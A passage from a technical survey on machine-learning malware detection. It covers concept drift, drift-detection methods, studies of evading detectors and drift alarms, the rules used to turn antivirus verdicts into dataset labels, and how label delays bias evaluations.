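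The paper also reports experiments on executable files with recorded dates of appearance. In one experiment, the researchers split the data at mid-April, with 60,000 malicious files on each side, and kept the false positive rate below 1%. They concluded that evaluations should respect the order in which files appear. Random cross-validation, the usual alternative, mixes old and new files in both training and testing, so the detector has already seen examples of what it is supposed to predict.

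Two later theories treat this dependence more generally. In strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues formalised in 2016, the designer first publishes a classifier. Each person it judges then changes their features from x to x′ if the gain from a better verdict exceeds the cost c(x, x′). The designer tries to choose the classifier that will do best after everyone has responded. In the example, this means comparing the 90 false alarms from flagging M with the malware that would get past any narrower rule. However, the designer has to know the attackers' cost function at least roughly, and an anti-malware vendor seldom does.

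Performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't model the attackers' reasons. It simply treats the data distribution as a function D(θ) of the deployed model's parameters θ. Repeated retraining then means choosing

θₖ₊₁ to minimise the average loss on data from D(θₖ).

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model change the data only slightly. The example violates the last condition, because flagging one more pattern moves all 100 malicious files to another pattern, and it has no stable detector. Real attackers are less coordinated and don't all react within a month, so real data should shift less abruptly, but not necessarily gradually enough for the theorem to apply.

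### Measurements of decay

By 2018, papers on Android malware were reporting F1 scores as high as 0.99. The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two faults in test design commonly inflated these scores. Some tests split the data in ways that no real detector could encounter, such as training on files newer than the test files. Others used an unrealistic proportion of malware. The researchers re-evaluated three published detectors under stricter rules on 129,000 apps that appeared over about three years. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. This work made decay measurable, but a falling score doesn't identify the cause.

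In *BODMAS*, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues (2021) tested older Windows malware detectors on each month's files from October 2019 to September 2020. They set every detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on validation files from its original dataset. A neural network trained on files from January 2017 to April 2019 had an F1 score of 98.0% on the validation files. Its score then declined unevenly, from 94.8% in October 2019 to 97.3% in April 2020 and 82.9% in September 2020. The score of a model made of decision trees, trained on the same data, fell only from 98.8% to 95.7%. The choice of model can therefore greatly affect how quickly a detector's performance declines.

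The researchers attribute part of the rise in missed malware to families that were absent from the training data. But false positives also rose in February 2020, when the neural network flagged 6.7% of benign files and the tree model 4.8%. By March both rates were below 0.4% again. Malware authors adapting to detection would not normally make benign programs look malicious, so the jump probably came from changes in benign software or an unusual sample that month.

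In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of a detector's decay. They used Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and trained a detector on the first six months. For each later month, they trained a second detector on the same data plus half of that month's files, and compared the two on the other half. Where the second detector did much better, the month contained something new. They also trained a third detector, adding only the malware from the extra half to the original data. It did about as well as the second, so changes in benign apps had contributed little to the decay in this dataset.

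Most of the decay came from two malware families. One, Dnotua, was missing from the first six months, and adding examples of it to the training data improved detection considerably. The other, Airpush, was there from the start but changed. A detector trained only on benign apps and early Airpush samples caught 51% of later Airpush samples, while one trained the same way on another family, Revmob, caught 100% of later Revmob samples. Revmob apps kept using the same web addresses, which the detector relied on.

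These results don't show that the developers of Dnotua or Airpush were reacting to detectors. A new family can appear because someone has started a new criminal business. The features that best explained the missed Dnotua files were a common web address for tracking and advertising and a function that starts a background service, and both also occur in benign apps. Chow and colleagues allow that some of the drift may come from how the features represent the apps. They analysed only the five largest of 177 families, so they would have missed a small family that was changing rapidly to avoid detection.

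*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* covers the longest period, with Android apps from 2008 to 2020. One of its two datasets was recorded on real phones and contains 36,755 benign and 41,382 malicious apps. The other comes from simulated phones. The study trained seven types of model on single years and tested them on later ones, and accuracy fell as the gap grew. It also trained models on all the years up to a given point. On the real-phone data, this raised average accuracy from 86.1% to 87.4% for detectors with static features, but lowered it from 78.2% to 69.3% for those with dynamic features, which counted apps' requests to the operating system. The study concludes that accumulated data generally helps with static features but not always with dynamic ones.

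The study also attacked the detectors by changing feature values, without building working apps. As the gap between training and test years grew, accuracy under attack fell further below that of a detector tested on its own year. An ageing detector may therefore become easier to evade while also missing more unaltered malware. Retraining only partly helped. For static features on real phones, it raised accuracy under attack from 59.6% to 61.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts that the attack overturned from 18.2% to 23.6%.

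The study calls the change between years natural drift and keeps it separate from its own attacks, but it doesn't measure how much of the change attackers caused. Many of the people who wrote the malware in the dataset were presumably trying to evade the detectors of their day, so the "natural" drift probably includes a good deal of adversarial drift.

None of these four studies can separate the two, because none records which detectors the malware authors faced or when they tested against them. *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race* presents a way to estimate how quickly malware campaigns appear and end, which comes closer to measuring what attackers do. But a campaign can also end because its operators were arrested or made enough money. Better evidence would come from a vendor that released a new detector to some customers before others and compared how the malware aimed at each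 group changed. Malware authors who target both groups would blur the comparison, but a sudden move towards patterns that only the new detector misses would be hard to explain as ordinary change.

### How drift detectors work

Vendors need to know that a malware detector has become unreliable before labels arrive. A drift detector examines new, unlabeled files and estimates which of the malware detector's verdicts the vendor shouldn't trust. Some methods compare each file with the training data, while others compare whole batches.

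Transcend, published in 2017, and its successor Transcendent, published in 2022, judge each file by a method called conformal evaluation. It needs a measure of how similar a file is to a class, such as its distance from the decision boundary on that class's side. As Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, describe it, the method first calculates a p-value for each class i:

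pᵢ(x) = share of training files in class i that are no more similar to the class than x is.

A low p-value means nearly all known members of the class fit it better than the new file does. The file's credibility is the p-value for the class the detector predicted. Its confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. A trustworthy verdict has high values for both.

Suppose a detector calls a file benign, but only 30 of 1,000 benign training files are at least as close to the boundary. The file's credibility is then 0.03. If 10 of 1,000 malicious training files fit the malicious class at least as badly as this file does, its confidence is 0.99. Yang, Lie and Papernot multiply credibility by confidence, which gives about 0.03 here. A typical benign file might have a credibility of 0.6 and a confidence of 1, giving 0.6. The first file looks suspicious because it barely qualifies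 as benign, and an attacker who stops as soon as the verdict changes will often produce such a file.

The original method is slow because it compares each training file with the rest of its class. Transcendent saves time by setting aside part of the training data for these comparisons.

CADE, from 2021, learns its own measure of distance. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also pulls files of the same class together while pushing different classes apart. CADE then finds the centre of each class in the compressed space. If d is a new file's distance from the centre of class i and mᵢ is the median distance for training files in that class, its anomaly score, as Yang, Lie and Papernot give it, is

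aᵢ = |d − mᵢ| / (b · mᵢ),

where b is a fixed constant. With a median of 2 and b set to 1.5, a file at distance 11 scores 3 and a file at distance 3 scores about 0.3. CADE uses the lowest score over all classes, so a file counts as drifting only if it fits none of them.

Transcendent and CADE can disagree about the same file. By Transcendent's measure, a file far on the benign side of the decision boundary fits the benign class very well. CADE flags that file as unusual if it is also far from every benign file in the training data.

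Both methods share a blind spot. In month 2 of the small example, the malware had exactly the same features as 40 benign files, so a method that looks at one file's features at a time could not have told them apart. A batch method could at least notice that the pattern had become more common. One widely used batch measure is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (c − r) · ln(c / r),

where r and c are the shares of old and new files in each category, and the sum runs over all categories. Between months 1 and 2, the share of files with M alone fell from 1.1% to 0.1%, and the share with M and A rose from 0.4% to 1.4%. The index is about 0.04. Practitioners commonly regard anything below 0.1 as negligible, yet the detector had gone from catching all the malware to catching none. Malware is rare enough that a complete failure to detect it may hardly affect the overall statistics.

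### The price of withholding a verdict

When a drift detector flags a file, the vendor can withhold the automatic verdict and ask an analyst to review the file. This makes the remaining automatic verdicts more reliable but gives analysts more work. The vendor also has to decide whether to let the file run during the review or make the user wait.

If a vendor withholds a share a of N files and an analyst spends h hours on each, the work takes a · N · h hours. In the Windows test of Yang, Lie and Papernot, analysts examine the 500 most drifted of one month's 6,212 files, or 8%. This would occupy about three analysts full-time at one hour per file, and more than 30 at the ten hours that a full analysis can take. In the Android test, they examine 500 of 4,103 files. Only 406 of the 4,103 are malicious, so even with a perfect ranking, analysts would examine 94 clean apps.

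In larger collections, even a small share of files is expensive to review. At EMBER2024's 50,500 files a week, withholding 1% of the verdicts would take about 13 full-time analysts at one hour per file, and withholding 8% would take about 100. He, Lei and colleagues (2024), who developed a drift-adaptation system called DREAM, complain that earlier methods give little guidance on how to adapt the detector after finding drift, and so lead to high labelling costs. Choosing the best files to label is a separate problem, but analysts can't tell from a drift alarm alone whether a file is new malware, altered malware or an unusual benign program.

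### Evading the detector and the drift alarm together

Evasive files are often unusual, so drift detectors might catch them even though they weren't designed to. In their 2025 survey, He and colleagues tested this on 1,000 malicious Android apps that a detector had recognised, which they altered with an attack that inserts code. With only 30 queries, the attack got 600 apps past a detector based on DREBIN and 551 past APIGraph. The researchers then ran the drift detector Transcendent on the apps that had got through, and counted an app as caught if both its credibility and its confidence were low. Transcendent caught most of them across various settings, and one variant caught nearly all.

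This is a promising result, but the survey doesn't measure how many ordinary files would set off the same alarm. The thresholds for "low" were quartiles of the scores of correctly classified files. At the highest setting, three quarters of such files have low credibility and three quarters have low confidence, so at least half must have both, and no vendor could withhold that many correct verdicts. At the lowest setting, the share with both could be anything from none to a quarter. He and colleagues recognise that real drift would cause false alarms, and suggest using the method soon after training, when few files have drifted. However, attackers need time to react to a new detector, so the method may be most needed later, when drift causes more false alarms.

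The attack in the survey was also not designed to avoid Transcendent. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, gave their attacker that second aim. The attacker has full access to a neural network trained on BODMAS and changes the malware's input features to lower its score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Acharya and Zhang then measured the difference between the score distributions of the altered and unaltered malware.

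With very small changes, the drift index stayed below 0.01 for the plain attack and for two of the three kinds of penalty, but only about 3% of the malware passed as benign. Even this may overstate the attack's success, because Acharya and Zhang count every malicious file that the detector classifies as benign after the change and don't report how many it missed before. In some of their most tightly penalised attacks, only 2.6% passed, so much of the 3% may be malware the detector would have missed anyway.

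Larger changes worked much better but were also easier to detect, and none of the highly successful attacks kept the index low. When the attacker could move each feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations, the plain attack succeeded for 72% of the malware and the index reached 0.51, above the 0.25 that conventionally marks a large shift. A penalty that compared whole batches of files gave a better trade-off when the limit was raised to 0.2 standard deviations, with 95% of the malware getting through and an index of 0.33. The paper's conclusion describes this kind of penalty as more detectable, which was true for very small changes but not for these larger ones.

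The comparison probably makes the attacks look easier to detect than they would be in practice. Every file in the altered batch was malware that the attacker had changed. A vendor would see such files mixed with far more benign ones, and couldn't separate out the malware to compare it without labels. The shift could then be too small to notice, as in the small example.

The test favours the attacker in another respect, because the attacker can change any of 2,381 features without having to produce a working program. Yang, Lie and Papernot let the attacker change only 17 of these Windows features, since changing the others could break the file, and the attacker can only increase their values. Their attacker knows 10% of the training data, trains substitute models on it and looks for one change that works on all malware. The attack succeeds only if the detector classifies a file as benign and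 the file is not among the 500 that analysts examine. These attacks also change only feature values.

Larger changes helped attackers evade the malware detector when it was used alone. On the Windows data, their success rate rose from 78% with the smallest changes to 100% with the largest. When CADE was also in use, larger changes could lower the success rate, because they gave the files feature values unlike anything in the training data. CADE therefore placed the files far from the centre of the benign class, even though the malware detector classified them as benign with high confidence. As the changes grew, the success rate fell less for attackers who used their own autoencoder to aim directly for the benign centre.

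Transcendent behaved differently because it measures distance from a boundary. Moving a file further to the benign side could make it look more typical, so large changes that helped it evade the malware detector also tended to help it evade Transcendent. On the Windows data, the combined attack succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the malware detector's internal representation of files than when it used a separately trained autoencoder. A drift detector built on the same model as the malware detector is likely to make the same mistakes.

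These findings are compatible with the survey's. An attack that stops as soon as the verdict changes leaves the file near the decision boundary, where Transcendent is most likely to flag it. An attack that moves the file further past the boundary can evade Transcendent, but CADE may flag it. A vendor could run both, though together they would flag more ordinary files, and neither study tested the combination. Real attackers would also find it hard to optimise against a drift alarm because they usually can't see its score. They may notice only that a verdict takes longer than usual.

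Ordinary drift can still help attackers. If analysts examine only the 500 strangest files each month, an evasive file escapes review by looking less strange than those. This is easier when a new version of Android has just made thousands of benign apps look unusual. A fixed threshold for strangeness would still flag the evasive file, but it would also flag the benign apps, and the analysts would have to find the malware among them.

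## How antivirus verdicts become ground-truth labels

The antivirus engines that supply most labels often disagree about a file, and each engine can change its verdict from one day to the next. Dataset builders therefore need a rule for turning dozens of verdicts into one label, and the choice of rule can greatly change the dataset.

### What a scanning service returns

When a user submits a file to VirusTotal, the service first checks whether it already has a report on a file with the same hash. If it doesn't, it passes the file to antivirus engines, according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025). Some vendors give VirusTotal a copy of their engine to run, and others scan the file on their own servers. VirusTotal stores the verdicts so other users can look them up.

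A VirusTotal report lists each engine's verdict and a total, such as 34 detections from 72 engines. *MH-1M* (2025), a paper on a large Android dataset, points out that VirusTotal does not itself decide whether the file is malicious. VirusTotal also doesn't rescan old files regularly. *Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) notes that the service relies on users to request new scans, so a stored report may be years out of date.

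The simplest way to get a label from a report is a threshold rule, which labels a file malicious if at least t engines flag it. Some researchers instead count only a few engines they trust, and others weight each engine by its reliability. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 conference papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of these, 22 didn't clearly explain how they processed the verdicts, and 82 of the other 93 used a threshold. In 50 of those 82, a single flag was enough. Ten papers relied on hand-picked engines, but their choices differed. One trusted five engines, only two of which were on another paper's list. Only 11 of the 115 papers accounted for verdicts changing over time.

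The engines on VirusTotal also differ from the products people install. Zhu and colleagues tested both versions from 36 vendors, with the desktop products offline. The VirusTotal version had a higher average detection rate for 25 vendors, and the desktop version had higher precision for 26. Labels based on VirusTotal are therefore probably "malicious" more often than the verdicts customers see.

### The same files under different rules

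*On the Lack of Consensus in Anti-Virus Decisions*, by Hurier, Allix and colleagues, compared two published rules for labelling apps malicious, using reports from 66 antivirus engines on about two million Android apps. The loose rule required one flag from any engine and labelled 689,209 apps malicious. The strict rule considered only ten popular engines, required flags from two of them, and removed every app that any engine had called adware. It kept 44,615 apps, about 6% of the first set.

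Part of this gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as malware, since the strict rule deliberately leaves out adware. But the engines also differed in how many apps they flagged. One flagged none and another flagged 367,435, and nine engines made as many detections as the other 57 combined. Under the loose rule, the engines that flag the most apps can supply a large part of the malware set whether or not they are accurate.

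A label can also depend on the date of the scan. Salem and colleagues describe two nearly identical apps from a public dataset whose creators labeled an app malicious if at least one engine flagged it. Fourteen engines flagged one app in reports from 2013 and none flagged the other, so the dataset listed the second as benign. When they requested new scans in 2018, 17 engines flagged each app. Six months later the counts had fallen to 11 and 10. Both apps would then have been labeled malicious under a threshold of ten engines, but benign under a rule that requires half of all engines.

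VirusTotal adds, removes and updates engines, so a threshold that works well one year may stop working well the next. Salem and colleagues trained a model to label apps from their VirusTotal reports, and it stayed accurate longer than fixed thresholds did. It still needed regular retraining on apps whose labels the researchers already trusted.

### Verdicts that change from day to day

To follow verdicts from the start, Zhu and colleagues selected 14,423 Windows files first uploaded to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. They had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 13 months and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

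The engines changed their verdicts about 2.57 million times, and 68% of these changes were part of brief glitches, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Most changes followed an engine update, but in 15% of cases an engine with the same version number and update date gave a different verdict on the same file, which the researchers couldn't explain.

A single flag is weak evidence. Only 19% of the files that no engine flagged on the first day remained unflagged throughout the study. When one flag was enough to label a file malicious, the labels of 42% of all files changed at least once, compared with 3% when two flags were required. The share stayed below 10% for thresholds from two to 31 flags, then rose to 30% at 40. Individual engines kept changing their verdicts, but the changes mostly cancelled out in each file's total number of flags.

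A stable label can still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues also made files whose true labels they knew. They produced 120 malicious files by obfuscating four ransomware programs (rewriting the code so that it is hard to read but still works). They made 80 benign files by obfuscating two harmless programs, and compiled another 156 harmless programs without obfuscation.

Thresholds between 2 and 15 engines worked well when the benign files were the ordinary programs, but no low threshold worked when they were the obfuscated programs. Reaching 95% precision then required flags from at least 45 engines, and that rule caught only about half of the malware. About a quarter of the engines flagged more than 70% of the harmless obfuscated files, apparently because they treated obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. Several engines that other researchers had singled out as trustworthy made this mistake.

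All the obfuscated files came from six programs, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other files. The kind of error matters more, because legitimate developers obfuscate their software too. If their programs are labeled malicious, a detector trained on those labels will learn to flag obfuscation. *LAMDA* (2025), a paper on an Android dataset spanning many years, cites research on classifying malware families in which errors tied to a file's features did more damage than random errors. Even a few such errors could lower accuracy substantially.

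### Weighing the engines

A threshold gives every flag the same weight, even though some engines raise far more false alarms than others. *Better Malware Ground Truth* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2015) uses a model in which each file has a hidden true label and each engine reports it with some errors.

Let y be 1 for a malicious file and 0 for a benign one, and let π be the share of files that are malicious. Engine j has a detection rate αⱼ and a false positive rate βⱼ, and its verdict vⱼ is 1 if it flags the file and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the engines make their errors independently of one another. The probability of a whole set of verdicts is then the product of the probabilities of the individual verdicts. For a malicious file and a benign file respectively, these products are

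L₁ = ∏ αⱼ^vⱼ · (1 − αⱼ)^(1 − vⱼ),

L₀ = ∏ βⱼ^vⱼ · (1 − βⱼ)^(1 − vⱼ).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the file is malicious:

P(y = 1 | v) = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀).

In a hypothetical case, three engines have detection rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and false positive rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Half of all files are malicious, and only the first engine flags the file in question. The likelihood of this result is L₁ = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 if the file is malicious and L₀ = 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0093 if it is benign. The probability that the file is malware is therefore 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.0093), or about 0.91, although a majority vote would label it benign.

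The first engine has so much influence because it flags malicious files 80 times as often as benign ones. The other two miss a lot of malware, so their clean verdicts are only weak evidence that a file is harmless. If only the third engine had flagged the file, the probability would have been 0.43.

The answer also depends on π, the share of files that are malicious. If π were only 0.5%, a flag from the first engine alone would mean a 5% probability that the file is malicious. The share is probably much higher on VirusTotal, because people tend to upload files they find suspicious, but nobody knows the exact figure.

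Nobody knows the engines' error rates either. Kantchelian and colleagues estimated them with expectation maximisation, a procedure that needs no labelled files. It starts from rough guesses and uses the formula above to calculate rᵢ, the probability that file i is malicious. It then uses these probabilities to update the error rates:

αⱼ = Σ rᵢvᵢⱼ / Σ rᵢ,

βⱼ = Σ (1 − rᵢ)vᵢⱼ / Σ (1 − rᵢ).

Here vᵢⱼ is engine j's verdict on file i, and the sums run over all files. A file with a 0.91 probability of being malicious counts as 0.91 of a malicious file and 0.09 of a benign one. In the simplest version, the new π is the average of the rᵢ. The procedure repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

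The verdicts alone can't show which group of files is the malware, because the model fits equally well if the two groups' labels are swapped. Identifying the malware requires further assumptions. According to *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2018), the model of Kantchelian and colleagues assumes that roughly half of the files are malicious and that engines miss a lot of malware but raise few false alarms.

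Kantchelian and colleagues tested the model on 279,327 programs that first appeared between January 2012 and June 2014. They compared its results with gold labels, which come from antivirus results taken long after a file appeared. The model predicted these labels more accurately than any rule that simply counted flags. They also trained a second model using some correct labels. With only 100 randomly chosen labelled files, it caught 80% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the best threshold rule caught 60%.

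If 100 labels are enough and each file takes an hour, a vendor could improve its labelling rule with a few weeks of one analyst's work. But the gold labels also came from antivirus engines, so the test mainly measures how well the models predict the engines' later verdicts. Zhu and colleagues object that the malware had no real ground truth and that the study assumed verdicts settle within four weeks. In their data, individual engines were still changing their verdicts after a year, though labels from a sensible threshold were much steadier.

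### Engines that move together

The model also assumes that engines make errors independently, and many don't. Zhu and colleagues compared the verdict histories of every pair of engines and found five groups, totaling 16 engines, whose members behaved almost identically. The largest group had six engines, and pairs within it had nearly the same history for 98% of the files on average.

*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) lists the main known reasons why antivirus engines' verdicts can be correlated: vendors license their engines to other companies, one company owns several products, or one product copies another's results. Zhu and colleagues found engines that tended to change their verdicts soon after others did. This doesn't prove copying, because both engines may rely on the same outside blacklist and one may update later.

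Suppose instead that the second and third engines in the example flag a file and the first doesn't. The probability of malware is 0.99. Now add five products that run copies of the first engine. They add no information, so the probability should stay at 0.99. But the model counts their clean verdicts as five more independent pieces of evidence, and the probability falls to 0.03.

Threshold rules have the same weakness. If the first engine wrongly flags a benign file, its five copies will flag it too, and six flags pass a threshold of five. Expectation maximisation can make matters worse because it estimates each engine's accuracy partly from its agreement with the others. Copies always agree with one another, so a large group of them may be rated very accurate and the engines outside it rated as often wrong.

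ClarAVy, a tool that identifies a malicious file's family, counts matching answers from related engines as one vote, then weights the votes with a version of the hidden-truth model. On two collections of malware, it was 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the previous leading tool. The method corrects only for known relationships between engines, and the paper says that other causes of correlation remain poorly understood.

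### Judging engines by labels they helped to make

When researchers use labels made from antivirus verdicts to measure an engine's accuracy, or to compare a new detector with existing ones, the result can be badly wrong.

Suppose researchers treat the majority vote of the three engines in the example as the truth. The vote catches only 79% of the malware, so about 39% of the files appear to be malicious instead of 50%. The first engine's false positive rate appears to be 8.7% instead of 1%, and nearly all of these false positives are malicious files that only the first engine caught. Its detection rate also looks too high, at 89% instead of 80%, because the vote labels much of the malware that the engine missed as benign. A new detector's false positive rate would be inflated too, since every malicious file that it caught and the vote missed would count as a false positive.

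Du and colleagues worked out how large this bias is. With many files, the share that a majority vote labels malicious approaches

πp₁₁ + (1 − π)p₀₁,

where p₁₁ and p₀₁ are the probabilities that the vote labels a malicious file and a benign file as malicious. They then developed corrected estimates of the true share of malware, each engine's error rates, and how often its verdicts are right. None of this requires ground truth. It does require independent engines, and each engine must be equally likely to miss any malicious file and equally likely to flag any benign one.

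This is possible because three engines provide as many separate numbers as there are unknowns. The seven unknowns are three detection rates, three false positive rates and π. Three engines can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the shares of these patterns add up to 1, so they provide seven separate numbers. Two engines would provide only three numbers for five unknowns. With more than three engines, researchers can use the extra numbers to check whether the engines are independent.

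However, agreement between engines can't reveal a mistake they all make. If no engine recognises a new malware family, its files get the same verdicts as benign ones. The method also fails if the engines hardly agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared VirusTotal with other scanners on add-ons for AI agents, and no two scanners agreed much more often than they would by chance. The scanners may have been checking for different problems, in which case there was no single hidden label to find.

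Du and colleagues recommend using as many engines as possible, as long as each is right more often than wrong on both malicious and benign files. About five would be enough if each had error rates below 10%, but no engine in their VirusTotal data was that accurate. The advice is weaker in practice because it assumes the engines are independent, and adding a copy of an existing engine doesn't help.

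Some researchers avoid the circularity by getting labels from people. *AV-Meter* evaluated engines on more than 12,000 malicious files that security staff had vetted by hand. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its Android family labels only from expert reports, because tools that combine engines' outputs can repeat an error that several engines share. These labels are more trustworthy, but they cover only the malware that experts chose to study.

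Circular labels can also arise without an antivirus engine. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) audited datasets that turn malware into pictures for image classifiers. In one, the family labels came from a standard clustering algorithm. Running the algorithm again on the files' raw bytes reproduced 77% of the labels, so a classifier could score well just by imitating the algorithm. Another dataset listed 19 programs as both malware and benign.

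### How current datasets assign labels

For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues collected each file's VirusTotal report within a day of its first upload and again at least 90 days later, and used the latest verdicts. They labeled a file as malware if five engines with no known ties to each other flagged it. This rule protects against errors that spread from one engine to others that copy it. Brief glitches are also unlikely to affect the label, because five unrelated engines would have to make the same error at once.

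The rule for benign files is stricter, since a single antivirus flag is enough to exclude a clean program. Discarding disputed files makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the dataset easier to classify than the files a detector handles in practice, which include disputed ones.

Attigah and Igbe (2026), in *MALET & Katalina*, also required five flags to label a program as malware in their macOS dataset. But they did not treat a program as benign just because no engine flagged it. Of 44,457 unflagged programs, they marked 25,835 as very probably benign, based on evidence such as a valid digital signature, a trusted publisher or a pass in Apple's automated malware check.

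There is good reason to be careful with antivirus verdicts, because they can be late or inconsistent. One program, linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group, was on VirusTotal for more than 15 months before any engine flagged it. The engines also gave inconsistent verdicts on 143 of 185 malicious files with identical structure.

About 85% of the unflagged programs carried a signature backed by a recognised authority, compared with 6% of the malicious ones. A detector trained on this data could therefore learn to treat signed programs as safe, even though some attackers obtain or steal valid certificates.

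In *Android Malware Detection with Weak Ground Truth Data*, DeLoach and colleagues train a model on known malware and treat all other apps as unlabelled, because an app that appears benign may be undetected malware. This approach worked well on noisy data and when few malicious examples were available.

Even antivirus labels can be hard to collect in large numbers. *RawMal-TF* abandoned a plan to label its files through VirusTotal because the free service allowed too few queries. EMBER2024's method needs at least two reports per file and a 90-day wait, which is practical for a research dataset but not for a vendor that must train a detector on this week's malware.

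## How late labels weaken detection and flatter test results

EMBER2024's 90-day wait gives antivirus engines time to correct their verdicts. A vendor that retrains every week has to use whatever labels exist that week, when many of the newest malicious files are still labeled benign. Training on these wrong labels makes the detector worse, but researchers who test with the corrected labels won't see this effect.

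### Why labels arrive late

Engines often miss new malware at first and catch up after an update. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which engines detected 66% of malware within 24 hours, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. *Towards more realistic evaluations* (Botacin and Gomes) cites research in which half of antivirus products took around 19 days to respond. Labels can also arrive months or even years after a file first appears, according to *Scalable Infrastructure for Malware Labeling and Analysis* (2019) from the security company Sophos, which combines labels from several internal and external sources.

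Sandboxes also cause delay. *ADAPT* (2025) notes that they can't keep up with the number of files people submit each day, so files wait in long queues. Suppose a vendor receives λ suspicious files a day and can analyse μ of them, where λ is larger than μ. After n days, the number of files waiting is

Q = (λ − μ) · n,

and a file that joins the queue then waits W = Q / μ days. With 1,000 files a day and capacity for 800, the queue holds 6,000 files after 30 days and a new file waits 7.5 days. After 90 days it waits 22.5 days.

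If submissions rise by 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100 files a day, the queue grows by 300 files a day instead of 200. Attackers can easily cause this by releasing many variants of the same malware. If submissions stayed at 1,000 a day, raising capacity to match would stop the queue from growing, but with 6,000 files already waiting, every new file would still wait six days. The vendor could instead keep its current capacity and analyse the newest files first. Then 800 files a day would get prompt labels, but the other 200 would never get any.

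Human analysts are scarcer still. Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) write in *SEED* that a typical analyst can review about 80 files a day. Botacin and Gomes give the same figure and cite Miller and colleagues, who used it as the size of a simulated review budget and did not measure how fast analysts work. Eighty files in an eight-hour day would allow six minutes each. That may be enough for a quick verdict on an easy file, but it is far faster than the pace of the analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed.

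### Missing labels become wrong labels

A file that no engine has flagged yet often enters the training data as benign. Suppose a new malware family produces 50 files in one week, all with the same feature pattern, and 10 benign files share that pattern. By the time the vendor retrains, engines have flagged 10 of the 50. Only 10 of the 60 files with this pattern are then labeled malicious, or 17%, so the new detector learns to classify such files as benign.

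Three months later, engines flag all 50 malicious files. A researcher who now trains a model on the same 60 files finds that 83% are malicious, and the model learns to block the pattern. No vendor could have built that model in the week the malware appeared.

Most recent unflagged files really are benign, so if the vendor left them out of the training data, the detector would be trained on recent malware without recent benign software to compare it with.

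### Three ways to test the same detector

Miller and colleagues measured how much the timing of labels matters. VirusTotal gave them a sample of about 1% of the programs submitted between January 2012 and June 2014, which contained 1.1 million distinct files. They called a file malicious if at least four of 32 engines flagged it. To get their gold labels, they requested new scans of every file with fewer than ten detections in February and March 2015, at least eight months after the files first appeared.

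Among files scanned more than once, 29.6% gained five or more detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost five or more. Most early labeling errors are therefore cases of malware labeled as benign.

The detector was a weighted sum of static and dynamic features. Miller and colleagues tested it in three ways and scored its verdicts against the gold labels each time. T is the date of training.

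| Test design | Training files | Training labels | Detection at 0.5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | From any date | Gold labels | 92% | 92% |
| Files in time order | From before T | Gold labels | 91% | 92% |
| Files and labels in time order | From before T | Labels known at T | 72% | 76% |

The second design gives the detector knowledge from the future, though it looks realistic because the training files are all from the past. A detector trained in March 2013 sees only files from before that date, but their labels draw on engine verdicts up to 2015. Recognising the first example is often the hard part of detecting new malware, since a detector that has one correctly labelled example can catch many variants. The second design supplies that first label immediately, so the detector doesn't have to recognise the example itself.

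Miller and colleagues call the third design temporally consistent labelling. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the detector missed 28% of the malware in this test but only 9% in the second, so using labels that would not yet have been available hid about two thirds of its misses.

Putting the files in time order made almost no difference by itself, probably because Miller and colleagues retrained the detector every week, so it never fell far behind. File order should matter more for a detector that goes months without retraining. The dataset also includes repeat submissions, so some test files had probably already appeared in training with their final labels, which would make the second design look even better.

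The third design may be too pessimistic for a vendor that rescans its files often. Because VirusTotal doesn't rescan files regularly, some training labels were older than they needed to be. To estimate the benefit of regular rescanning, Miller and colleagues repeated the test but released each file's gold label after a fixed wait. At a 1% false positive rate, detection rose from 76% to 80% with a four-week wait and to 84% with a one-week wait.

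Even a one-week wait left detection eight points below the 92% that immediate gold labels gave. Half of the original 16-point gap came from files less than a week old, which vendors have had the least time to study. Real rescanning would help less than these figures suggest, because engines may still miss a file after one or even four weeks.

The data are more than a decade old, and the gold labels again come from antivirus engines. The experiment still isolates the effect of label timing well because the second and third designs use the same files and the same kind of model. In a related experiment on this dataset, a small number of simulated expert reviews recovered most of the lost detection.

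### Counting how long malware goes undetected

A detection rate counts a missed file once, whether the detector catches it the next day or never. Botacin and Gomes propose a measure called exposure, which counts the file again in every period in which it stays undetected:

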